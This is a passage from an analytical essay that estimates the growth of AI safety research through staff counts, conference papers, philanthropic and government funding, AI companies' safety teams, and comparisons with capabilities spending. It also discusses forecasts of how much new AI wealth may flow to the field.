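| UK AI Security Institute's budget, as planned in 2025 | £66 million (2025/26) | £60 million (2026/27) | −9% |

### People

The 40% figure comes from two counts by the same person. In 2022, they estimated that 300 full-time equivalents (FTEs) worked on technical AI safety and 100 on non-technical work, mainly policy and advocacy. In September 2025, they estimated 600 technical and 500 non-technical FTEs. For the 2025 count, they used an AI research tool and ordinary web searches to find organisations, then guessed how many staff each had from its team page, LinkedIn and recent output. The list has 70 technical organisations, three of them closed, and 45 non-technical ones.

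Part of the apparent growth comes from a more thorough search. The 2025 list includes founding dates, so it also provides an estimate of staff in 2022. Organisations that existed by then account for about 400 technical and 300 non-technical staff, or 700 in total instead of 400. By this measure, the field grew 1.6-fold in three years, not 2.75-fold. But this measure understates growth, because it assumes that every organisation has always been its present size. For example, it counts 30 technical safety researchers at Google DeepMind in every year since 2010. The true growth rate was probably between 16% and 40% a year.

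If the field kept growing at those rates, it would have had about 1,300–1,500 staff by September 2026. This extrapolation doesn't include any extra hiring that followed the large increase in donations in 2026.

Readers of the 2025 count found several errors. Apart Research, which runs AI safety research programmes, appears twice, with 10 people in one row and 40 in another. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI estimated that it had 18 technical staff, not the 10 listed. Someone at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence said the list overcounts the centre by crediting it with 25 people, since perhaps only a quarter of its work concerns the risks of very advanced AI.

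The biggest problem is that the method looks for organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations. It misses many academics who work on safety in ordinary computer science departments and several Chinese groups, including some with "safety" in their names. One reader noticed that the compiler had raised the technical staff figures for earlier years, and inferred that the true number in 2025 was probably 50–100% higher than the estimate, which would mean 900–1,200 technical staff.

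A count that misses the same share of the field each year understates the field's size but still measures its growth rate correctly. This count may understate growth too, because its compiler suspects that academic work on safety has grown faster than the dedicated organisations.

AI governance research appears to have grown. The number of researchers listing "AI governance" as an interest on Google Scholar rose from 45 in 2022 to more than 300 by 2025, or about 88% a year. Researchers choose these labels themselves, though, so some may have renamed work they were already doing.

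### Papers

Counting papers includes academics regardless of what their department is called. A project published in 2026 covered all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three of the main machine-learning conferences. It used a language model to classify each paper, based on its title and abstract, into one of four groups: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities.

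| Year | Safety's share | Safety papers | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The number of safety papers rose much faster than their share of conference papers because the conferences grew quickly. The number is more useful for estimating how many people are already looking for good ideas in AI safety, while the share is better for judging how much attention machine-learning researchers give to safety compared with their other work.

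A language model that reads only abstracts can wrongly count a paper as safety research or wrongly leave it out. Researchers write abstracts partly to promote their work, so they have more reason to mention safety as it becomes more fashionable, and the model can't check whether the experiments have much to do with it. The model may also overlook a useful paper about how neural networks work because the abstract never mentions safety. The word "alignment" is ambiguous too, since some researchers use it for making a chatbot more helpful and others for preventing an AI system from pursuing goals of its own.

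Most papers aren't about safety, so even a small error rate could noticeably inflate the safety count. If the model wrongly labelled 2% of the roughly 11,000 other papers in 2026 as safety, about 220 of the 999 papers with that label would be false positives. Safety's true share would then be about 6.5%, still nearly seven times the 2022 figure. The error rate must have been below 2% in 2022, when the model labelled only 1% of papers as safety. Mistakes could therefore have exaggerated the growth, but they are unlikely to explain most of it.

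It is harder to tell whether the papers help to prevent severe harm. The project's researchers considered scoring each paper's relevance to existential risk, but found that language models did this badly and that people sometimes disagreed with each other. Their total therefore includes narrow papers only loosely connected to the worst risks. It also leaves out rejected papers, workshop papers, reports and blog posts, which make up a large part of AI safety research.

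Most of the growth in papers came from outside the organisations and funders that specialise in AI safety. The project searched the papers' full text for links to a list of such groups and found links in five of the nine safety papers from 2019, but in only 150 of the 954 it could retrieve from 2026. Papers with no known link account for about 85% of the increase. The search probably missed around a tenth of the links, too few to change the result.

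A donor who counts only dedicated organisations would therefore overlook most of the people publishing on AI safety. Counting every paper equally, however, may lead the donor to greatly overestimate how many people work on the particular problem they want to solve.

### Some subfields are still tiny

| Topic | Safety papers at the three conferences, 2019–2026 |
|---|---|
| Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) | 657 |
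| Alignment training (training models to behave as intended) | 457 |
| Adversarial robustness (resisting inputs designed to fool a model) | 298 |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) | 286 |
| Evaluations of dangerous capabilities | 55 |
| Scheming and deception by AI systems | 34 |
| Policy and governance | 26 |
| Control (limiting the harm a model could do even if it were working against its users) | 9 |

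The four largest topics account for nearly three-quarters of safety papers. Adversarial robustness was the largest topic from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. Research on scheming and on dangerous capabilities grew from almost nothing.

Topics rank differently by staff than by papers. The 2025 list has 100 people at organisations that specialise in evaluations. They all work at METR, Apollo Research or the UK AI Security Institute, which the list dates to 2023. That is a lot of people for a topic with 55 conference papers, perhaps because evaluators often write reports for companies and governments instead. The gap is wider for policy, which has about 500 staff and 26 papers, because policy research mostly appears outside machine-learning conferences. Control is small by both measures, with 11 people at organisations that specialise in it.

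Some topics also stop looking like safety research once they succeed. Safety researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. It is now a standard way to make chatbots useful. One search found 25 preprints on the method in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025. Counting all of these as safety research makes the field look much larger and faster-growing than counting none of them.

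### Philanthropic money

A digest of AI safety funders from August 2026 gives the following figures, in millions of dollars.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026, expected | Basis for the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 | The funder also expects to exceed this |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 | Twice the amount for January to June |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | A guess at AI safety's part of $1 billion in planned giving |
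| Macroscopic Ventures | 30 | 100 | A job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 | The middle of a $20–40 million range |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | A guess |
| Five smaller funds | 19 | 30 | Mostly guesses |
| Total | 554 | 1,780 | |

Coefficient Giving accounts for most of the total, and its own figures largely agree with the digest's. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and the funder expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. The digest adds up public grants by two of the funder's programmes to get $400 million for 2025. Those grants may include some policy work, or work on other catastrophic risks, that the $351 million leaves out. Using $351 million instead would make the 2025 total about $505 million.

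The increase is large even for this funder. Its chief executive, Berger (2026), reports in *2025 Letter from the CEO* that it directed just over $1 billion to all its causes in 2025, including global health and farm animals. A year later it expected to commit that much to AI safety alone. It committed $352 million of this in August 2026, slightly more than it committed to AI safety in all of 2025.

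Commitments are an unreliable measure of current work because a grant can pay for several years of research but counts toward the total for the year the funder approves it. If grantees spend the August money over three years, the work it pays for will grow much more gradually than the commitments did.

The figures for Longview and the OpenAI Foundation, which together make up a third of the expected total, are much less certain. Longview mainly advises wealthy donors, and a few large gifts early in the year could have made its first half unusual. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI, has a programme on "AI resilience" that includes biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people, so even an exact figure for it might not measure AI safety funding. Even if the OpenAI Foundation gave nothing and Longview gave nothing after June, the 11 funders would still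 give about $1.36 billion in 2026, nearly two and a half times the 2025 total.

Macroscopic's $100 million could be too high because the advertisement may refer to all its giving, including its support for animal welfare and work on democracy.

Some money appears in the table twice, because some funders give to others. Coefficient Giving supports BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now makes small grants, and another fund makes grants through Manifund, an online funding platform. This double counting can't affect the total much, since the five smaller funds account for only about 2% of it. Longview could add more double counting if some of the donors it advises also report the same grants.

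The table also leaves out some funders. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* programme offers about $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer. Astralis runs it with Macroscopic, so adding all $10 million to the table might count Macroscopic's contribution twice. Investors had put about $268 million into AI safety start-ups by mid-2026, though they expect a return. None of these figures includes what AI company employees may later give from their shares.

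Lists of individual grants show much slower growth. One database of named grants, which includes government money, has about $242 million for 2022 and 2023 (about $121 million a year) and $335 million for the two and a half years to June 2026 ($134 million a year). But Coefficient Giving alone reports more for 2025 than the database has for the whole later period, so the database must be missing a lot of recent money. It also has only about $1 million for interpretability, the topic with the most papers. Grants to a whole organisation don't show up under a topic, and companies such as Anthropic pay for their own interpretability research.

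### Government money

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023, tests advanced AI models and studies how to make them safer. DSIT (2025), the department responsible for it, planned to give it £66 million in 2025/26, then £60 million a year until 2029/30 to maintain its existing work. The 2025/26 budget is equivalent to nearly $90 million, which would have ranked second among the philanthropic funders in 2025.

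So for a while, Britain planned a small cut while donors planned to give three times as much. Then, in October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for the institute. If the institute spends this evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, its annual budget will rise from £60 million to £100 million.

The announcement listed the institute's £120 million under "AI security", alongside £165 million for biosecurity, £60 million for cyber defences and £70 million for finding weaknesses in important computer systems. Much of that work uses AI to defend against attacks and disease. The new money for AI safety is £415 million if all of it counts, but £120 million for a reader interested mainly in whether AI systems themselves are safe.

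Other public funders have made smaller grants. The database of named grants lists $74 million from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, about $37 million from Canada and roughly $20 million each from Australia and the US National Science Foundation. These totals cover several years, so they can't be added directly to the institute's annual budget.

Joint programmes create another risk of double counting. The institute leads the Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems behave as people intend. In February 2026, the UK government announced that the project had more than £27 million for about 60 research projects (*OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*). Of this, £5.6 million came from OpenAI, and the other supporters included Anthropic, Schmidt Sciences and agencies in Canada and Australia. The same money could therefore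 be counted once as company, philanthropic or foreign government funding, and again in a British total.

For example, the Canadian AI research institute Amii (2026) reports that two of its researchers will each receive $165,000 from a Canadian AI safety programme as part of the Alignment Project. Both countries can reasonably include these grants in their figures, but a worldwide total should count them only once.

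The £27 million also can't be treated as an annual budget. In February the government said a second round of grants would open in the summer. But the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, although the institute expects to offer other academic grants.

Government staff are hard to count too. The UK AI Security Institute says it has more than 100 technical staff, but the 2025 list includes only 50, plus 25 governance staff. The institute may have hired more people since, or the list's compiler may have left out people who work on subjects such as cyberattacks.

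### Safety teams at AI companies

Estimates differ most for the companies that build the most advanced models. The 2025 list counts 105 safety staff, with 40 at Anthropic, 40 at Google DeepMind and 25 at OpenAI. The last two figures include governance staff, and the list omits xAI. In March 2026, Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, estimated that the people at AI companies who focus on safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. Mentat's summary of that column, *Safety's rounding error*, gives the count as about 373 people at those three companies and xAI, or 3.4% of more than 11,000 employees. About 200 of them worked at OpenAI and only two or three at xAI.

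Replacing the 2025 list's figures with Olson's would raise the estimate for the whole field from about 1,100 people to nearly 1,400. This doesn't show that the companies' safety teams more than tripled in six months, because the two counts may cover different work. The 2025 list aimed to include teams working full-time on technical safety or interpretability, and estimated their size partly from published research. Mentat points out that Olson's count doesn't define "safety". At OpenAI it could include people who stop users from getting dangerous information, as well as those who study whether future systems might deceive their developers.

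In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team and promised it 20% of the company's computing power over four years, but it disbanded the team in May 2024. That August, *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported a former researcher's estimate that nearly half of the staff who had once focused on the safety of artificial general intelligence had left. A count of those specialists would have fallen sharply in 2024, even if the company was hiring more people to make its current products safe.

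These figures come from a columnist, a former employee and a list compiled from public information. A yearly headcount from each company, broken down by type of safety work, would be more useful than any of them. It would still be hard to decide whom to count, because the people who train a chatbot to follow instructions also help determine whether it behaves safely. Counting all of them as safety staff would make the field look much less neglected, even though no more people would be working on control or deception.

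## Should AI safety be measured against spending on AI capabilities?

People who want more money for AI safety often point out how little it gets compared with AI capabilities, the work of making AI systems more able. Eleven philanthropic funders expected to give about $1.8 billion to AI safety in 2026, while four technology companies planned capital investments of more than $700 billion. Many conclude from such a ratio that another dollar for safety must be unusually valuable.

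The conclusion mixes up absolute and relative neglect. AI safety is neglected in absolute terms if it gets few resources in total, and in relative terms if it gets few compared with something else, such as capabilities. The neglectedness factor in the identity, 1/R, depends only on the resources that already go to the problem, so it measures absolute neglect. Capabilities spending can still raise or lower the value of safety work by changing its importance or tractability.

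### What counts as capabilities spending?

The largest figures are for data centres and the chips inside them. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expected capital spending of $720–740 billion in 2026. They spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (EconoTimes, 2026) cites a July estimate from the data firm FactSet of nearly $800 billion for the biggest cloud companies. That estimate is higher because it includes finance leases and customers' prepayments.

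Much of this money pays for buildings and chips that serve customers rather than for research on better models. Most of Amazon's $220 billion, for example, is for its division that rents computing to other businesses.

Capital spending also counts the full price of long-lasting equipment when it is bought. Google invested $51.4 billion in the third quarter, nearly all of it in technical infrastructure. About 65% of the infrastructure money went on servers and networking, which typically last six years, and the rest on data centres, which last between seven and 40. Spread over those lifetimes, the $51.4 billion comes to roughly $6–8 billion a year. Safety grants mostly pay salaries, so it is better to compare them with this yearly cost.

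AI companies' research budgets would be an even fairer comparison, but their published accounts give only upper limits. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.3 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). That total isn't split between research and serving customers. The company's revenue was $16.3 billion and its operating loss was $0.7 billion, so its operating costs were about $17 billion.

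OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). Its operating loss was about $10.9 billion (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*), which implies costs of about $21 billion for the quarter. At these rates, the two companies would spend nearly $120 billion a year on everything, including sales staff and running their chatbots for free users. An unknown share of that goes to research. The total excludes AI research at Google, Meta and Chinese companies.

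Adding the AI companies' costs to the data-centre figures would count some money twice, because AI companies rent much of their computing from the big cloud companies. Long-term spending commitments also aren't comparable with a year's grants. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion, more than 20 times its current yearly costs.

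| Measure of AI safety | Compared with | Safety's relative size |
|---|---|---|
| Expected philanthropic giving in 2026 | The four technology companies' capital spending | 1/410 |
| Expected philanthropic giving in 2026 | All OpenAI's and Anthropic's costs, at the rates above | 1/66 |
| Safety staff at four AI companies | All their employees | 1/29 |
| Safety papers at the main machine-learning conferences in 2026 | All papers there | 1/12 |

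AI safety looks much smaller relative to capabilities when measured by spending than by people or papers, mainly because capabilities work uses so much computing. The number of people is a more relevant measure if progress in safety depends mostly on researchers having good ideas, but spending is more relevant if progress depends on experiments with the largest models.

### Does a tiny ratio mean a high marginal value?

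The answer depends on how safety spending (S) and capabilities spending (C) together determine the danger. Three simple illustrative models, none of them fitted to data, give three different answers. Suppose S is $2 billion a year and C is $60 billion, about half of OpenAI and Anthropic's total spending.

In the first model, the chance of avoiding disaster rises with k × ln(S/C), so each doubling of the ratio adds the same amount. Because ln(S/C) equals ln(S) − ln(C), another dollar of safety spending adds k/S, however large C is. If each doubling of the ratio adds 10 percentage points, doubling C lowers the chance by 10 points, but the next $100 million for safety adds 0.7 points whether or not C has doubled.

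The second model works like a raffle. Every dollar buys one ticket, and the chance of avoiding disaster is safety's share of the tickets, S/(S + C). Another safety dollar is then worth C/(S + C)². When S is far below C, this is close to 1/C, so doubling C roughly halves the value of a safety dollar. In this model, a tiny ratio of S to C is a bad sign for the value of more safety spending, because each new ticket is one among so many. For a given S, the next safety dollar is worth most when C equals S.

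In the third model, safety spending prevents disaster only if it reaches some fixed share of C. If everyone knew that the share was 5%, safety would need $3 billion, and a donor who gave $100 million towards the missing $1 billion would achieve nothing unless others gave the rest. If C then doubled, safety would need $6 billion and the gap would grow to $4 billion. More realistically, people might think the required share is around 5%, with a two-thirds chance that it lies between 3.3% and 7.5%.

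The table shows how many percentage points the next $100 million adds to the chance of avoiding disaster, with S fixed at $2 billion.

| Capabilities spending (C) | Logarithm of the ratio | Raffle | Threshold of about 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 billion | 0.7 | 0.52 | 0.2 |
| $30 billion | 0.7 | 0.29 | 3.6 |
| $60 billion | 0.7 | 0.16 | 3.1 |
| $120 billion | 0.7 | 0.08 | 0.1 |

The numbers can be compared within a column but not across columns, because their sizes depend on each model's assumptions. The threshold model is the only one in which an extra dollar of safety spending can become more valuable as C grows, and this happens only while safety spending is comfortably above the share it probably needs. Once C has far outgrown safety spending, further growth in C makes the next dollar spent on safety nearly worthless.

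The models also differ on how much absolute neglect matters. In the logarithmic model, doubling safety's budget halves the value of the next dollar. In the raffle model, doubling it from $2 billion to $4 billion cuts that value by only 6%, because safety would still hold few of the tickets. The raffle model's curvature, η, is about 0.06, so returns are almost constant.

I would not put much weight on the raffle model, since a good safety idea can protect every AI system, even if it received less funding than the research that produced those systems. The threshold model is more plausible, but hardly anyone could say with confidence where the threshold lies. If the required share is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.1% and 100% of C on a logarithmic scale, the threshold model becomes the logarithmic one, and C again has no effect on the value of the next dollar.

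### How capabilities growth changes the value of safety work

The popular argument does hold if capabilities growth raises the stakes, just as a better seat belt saves more lives in a country with more cars. Suppose that the harm from AI grows in proportion to C, and that each doubling of safety spending removes the same fraction of the harm AI would otherwise do. The marginal value of a safety dollar is then proportional to C/S, so it is high when safety spending is tiny relative to capabilities spending. This requires safety methods to spread to more and more AI systems at little extra cost. It also requires the stakes to keep growing, which they can't do forever if the worst outcome is human extinction.

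More capable models also give safety researchers better things to study. Nobody could run experiments on how a model deceives its users until models could hold a conversation. Early researchers had to guess what future systems would be like, and some of their work turned out not to apply.

But fast progress can also make safety work obsolete. If designs are replaced every two years instead of every four, a method for inspecting models that works on only one design does about half as much good. Work that applies to many designs loses less of its value.

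Later AI systems may also do safety research more cheaply. If a type of study will cost a tenth as much in two years, a donor who waits can fund ten times as many of them. But waiting is a mistake if people need the results sooner, for instance to decide whether to trust AI systems with safety research.

### If AI comes early, fewer people will have worked on safety

Faster AI progress also leaves less time for safety spending to accumulate. Suppose the safety field spends $2 billion this year and increases its spending by 20% a year. If dangerous AI arrives in three years, the field will have spent about $7 billion by then. If it arrives in ten years, the total will be about $52 billion. With logarithmic returns, an extra dollar is about seven times as likely to change the outcome in the three-year case. So even if the three-year case is only one-seventh as likely as the ten-year case, work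 aimed at either is about equally valuable.

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, made this argument when most people thought advanced AI was decades away. He pointed out that only people already around could prepare for AI that came early, while many others would have the chance to prepare if it came late. He compared AI arriving within 20 years ("soon") with AI arriving in 20 to 70 years ("later"), and asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to estimate four ratios.

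| Ratio | Median estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI comes soon / chance that it comes later | 0.22 | 0.17–1.7 |
| Relevance of today's work if AI comes soon / if it comes later | 1.5 | 0.5–3 |
| Total work by the deadline if AI comes later / if it comes soon | 10 | 1.4–30 |
| Past work aimed at later AI / past work aimed at AI that comes soon | 3 | 1–10 |

Cotton-Barratt's first model assumes that extra work today doesn't affect how much others do. Multiplying the first three medians gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so work aimed at early AI is about three times as valuable as work aimed at later AI. His second model assumes the opposite extreme, that work attracts more work, so a field that is 1% bigger today stays 1% bigger until the deadline. Only the chances and the amount of past work then matter, not the date. That gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work aimed at later AI is about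 one and a half times as valuable.

These numbers come from between five and eight people, who disagreed a lot. The first model gives 0.12 with the lowest estimate of each ratio and 153 with the highest. Cotton-Barratt concluded only that neither kind of work was better by several orders of magnitude, and that early scenarios might deserve more attention than they were getting. He suspected that people avoided them partly because they feared looking silly if AI didn't arrive.

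The result also depends on assuming logarithmic returns, as he acknowledged. If η is 0.5, ten times as much total work reduces the value of the next unit only to about a third, and the first model's answer falls from 3.3 to about 1. With constant returns, it falls to 0.33, which favours work on later AI.

Someone who now thinks the two periods are equally likely would replace 0.22 with 1, and the first model's answer would rise to 15. But AI safety has grown recently, so early scenarios will get more work than Cotton-Barratt's colleagues probably expected, which lowers the answer again. The argument fails if there is too little time for anything to help. If every workable solution needs at least $10 billion of research and the field will spend only $7 billion before the deadline, another $1 million is wasted.

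### How fast is capabilities research speeding up?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

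The main evidence is an index combining many benchmarks, on which the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, and that they tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of it. If they are right, each dollar of capabilities spending buys more progress than it did a year ago, and C measured in dollars understates how fast capabilities work is growing. Mowshowitz describes using AI to improve AI as the core of Anthropic's business plan.

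The evidence has serious gaps. It covers one company and mostly involves tasks with clear answers. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't properly check the conclusion. Faster progress also doesn't mean the models were already very dangerous. METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but considered it plausible that the models had crossed an early warning threshold.

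Suppose dangerous AI was six years away at the old pace, and the safety field's spending grows as in the earlier example. The field would have spent about $20 billion by then. If the whole industry now moves twice as fast, dangerous AI is three years away and the field spends only $7 billion before it arrives. Under logarithmic returns, this makes the next safety dollar 2.7 times as valuable. If the industry moves 1.4 times as fast, the next dollar is 1.7 times as valuable. The world is more dangerous in both cases, because the field gets less done before dangerous AI arrives.

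Revenue is another sign of how much money companies will have for computing. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the leading AI companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year in early 2026. Growth has since slowed at Anthropic, where Mowshowitz reports 45% growth in the third quarter, equivalent to about 4.4-fold a year.

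It isn't clear whether safety spending is falling further behind capabilities spending. Philanthropic funders expected to give about 3.2 times as much to safety in 2026 as in 2025. That is faster growth than the 84% rise in the technology companies' capital spending, but slower than the 3.8-fold rise in Anthropic's spending on computing.

### Work that serves both safety and capabilities

Some work makes AI both safer and more capable. A tool that shows why a coding model makes mistakes can help its developer remove dangerous behaviour and sell a better product. Measuring progress can also serve both purposes. Anthropic told METR that its own redactions were meant to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers", although outsiders needed the same information to judge the risk.

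All three models depend only on the ratio of S to C, so the same size of side effect would cancel a project's benefit in each. If S is $2 billion and C is $60 billion, a $100 million safety project raises S by 5%. To cancel that benefit, the project would also have to help capabilities as much as a 5% increase in C, which is $3 billion, or 30 times the amount added to S. A tiny ratio is therefore a reason to tolerate some help to capabilities, even in the models where it is not a reason to expect a high marginal value.

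A successful technique could still exceed that limit. If every AI company adopts it and their research becomes 5% more productive, the harm cancels the benefit of the whole project. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, now standard in chatbots, may have increased productivity by more than that. Both the harm and the benefit are smaller if the companies would soon have found the technique themselves.

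AI companies also have commercial reasons to pay for safety work that improves their products. A business won't buy a coding agent that deletes its files, so AI companies will pay to prevent that whether or not donors help. Donors can make more difference by funding work with little commercial value, such as independent safety checks that might delay the release of a profitable model.

Dual-purpose work also makes S hard to measure. If 5% of the $60 billion counts as safety research, S rises from $2 billion to $5 billion, and under the logarithmic model the next safety dollar is worth 60% less. A donor who wants to fund independent checks should leave most of that $3 billion out of the count, since companies aren't spending it on such checks.

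## Can AI safety organisations use much more money well?

An organisation's room for more funding is how much more it could spend before the value of its spending falls below a stated bar. Its absorptive capacity is how fast it can turn new money into good work with the people it has or can hire.

Suppose an AI safety lab spends $5 million a year. A grantmaker asks what the lab would do with more money, compares the answer with what the lab has achieved so far, and estimates the value of each block of spending.

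| Extra spending per year | What it would pay for | Value per dollar, relative to the bar |
|---|---|---|
| First $2 million | Four researchers the lab has already interviewed | 3 times |
| Next $3 million | A second team, whose leader the lab hasn't found yet | 1.5 times |
| Next $5 million | An office in another country | 0.7 times |

The lab has room for $5 million, or $4 million if the grantmaker expects another funder to give $1 million. But the lab can use only $2 million this year, because finding a team leader takes time. If the grantmaker halved its bar for funding, the lab would have room for $10 million, but it wouldn't hire any faster.

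Two well-informed people can therefore disagree about whether an organisation needs money. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* is a recruitment post from Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder. A commenter on the post said that five organisations, including METR and the training programme MATS, could each use another $10 million. Coefficient Giving's recruiter gave several reasons why a good organisation might still have a funding gap. The extra work might fall below the funder's bar, or the organisation might want money from other donors, have only recently become able to use more, or be waiting for review. Only the first reason means that the money would do too little good.

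The curvature formula gives a rough estimate of how much a whole field can grow before its marginal returns fall to the bar. If the next dollar does three times as much good as the bar requires, a field with logarithmic returns can triple its spending. With η = 0.5, it can grow ninefold. A field that spends $1 billion a year could therefore spend another $2 billion a year in the first case and $8 billion in the second.

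### How much of the new AI wealth will go to safety?

Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026. Its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) values this pledge at $112 billion at the offering price. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that the shares were offered at $83, opened at $111.50 and ended the week at $88.30. The pledge was therefore worth about $150 billion when trading opened and $119 billion at the end of the week.

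| Source | Size | When it can be spent | Amount for AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's founders | $112 billion at the offering price | As sale restrictions end, over about a year | No stated share |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 5% of shares, or about $56 billion at the offering price | After stockholders approve it | No stated share |
| Anthropic's staff | Uncertain | Mostly from spring 2027 | Each donor decides |
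| OpenAI Foundation | $167 billion at the end of 2025 | At least $1 billion planned for 2026 | Perhaps $250 million in 2026 |

Most insiders have to wait before they can sell. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) reports that staff and directors other than the founders could sell up to 10% of the group's restricted holdings on the first day. Four more batches, of 303–353 million shares each, become available between 15 December and 2 February. Another 1.7 billion shares follow once Anthropic has reported its 2026 results, with more released over the next year.

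The Public Benefit Fund may do little for AI safety research. Anthropic says in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) that it will keep its safety research in-house, and suggests that the Fund might make large donations to nonprofits or pay particular groups of people directly. Its main example is help for workers who lose out because of AI. The board can add another 2% of shares for each 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) points out that when Anthropic announced the plan, it hadn't disclosed who would oversee the Fund or receive its money.

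EconoTimes also reports that the Fund and earlier pledges cover roughly 20% of Anthropic's shares. The founders' pledge is about 10% and the Fund is 5%, which leaves around 5% for other pledges, presumably mostly from staff. Those other pledges would be worth about $55 billion at the offering price. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Bradley Olson, 2026) reports that about half of Anthropic's employees take part in its donation-matching scheme.

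The OpenAI Foundation has given away very little of its wealth so far. Its $167 billion was in OpenAI shares and rights to shares, and it made about $41 million in grants in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). That is 0.025% of its holdings, and even $1 billion in 2026 would be only 0.6%. AI resilience is one of its three programmes, alongside life sciences and civil society. One recent round of grants gave $50 million to 163 nonprofits working on local services, arts and journalism, according to the Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026). The $250 million for AI safety in the table is a guess from the *AI safety funder bulletin*.

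Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy across all causes. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* traces this figure to an estimate by Stripe's Nan Ransohoff, who assumed that donors would give away 10% a year of roughly $370 billion. Few technology fortunes have been given away that quickly, and the historian Benjamin Soskis told AsiaOne that not many tech executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

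### A model in which money arrives before the field is ready

Chuzeville's *AI safety philanthropic capital* (July 2026) models how much of this wealth might reach AI safety, strictly defined. The estimate depends on the size of the assets, when owners can sell them, how much they pay out each year and how much of that goes to safety. In the main scenario, annual funding jumps from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028 and stays there until 2035. But the field can use only $0.92 billion responsibly in 2028. Its capacity catches up with funding in 2033, after about $20 billion has been delayed or gone elsewhere. Chuzeville presents this as a scenario, not a forecast, and invites corrections.

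The inflow depends on assumptions about how much donors will give. In the model, founders give AI safety $3.68 billion a year, or 4.7% of $78.3 billion of their wealth, and the OpenAI Foundation gives $3.17 billion a year, or 1.4% of its $221.5 billion. Neither the founders nor the foundation has promised to give this much. If the founders gave 1% a year instead, the total would fall from $6.84 billion to about $4 billion.

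News since July points the other way. At the offering price, the founders' pledge was worth $112 billion, and 4.7% of that each year is $5.3 billion. Anthropic's listing also means founders could start giving on a large scale in 2027, a year earlier than in the model. The main scenario leaves out employees' donations. Chuzeville's cautious estimate of employees' charitable assets is $10.9 billion, but the 20% figure suggests a total closer to the $60 billion used as an alternative in the model.

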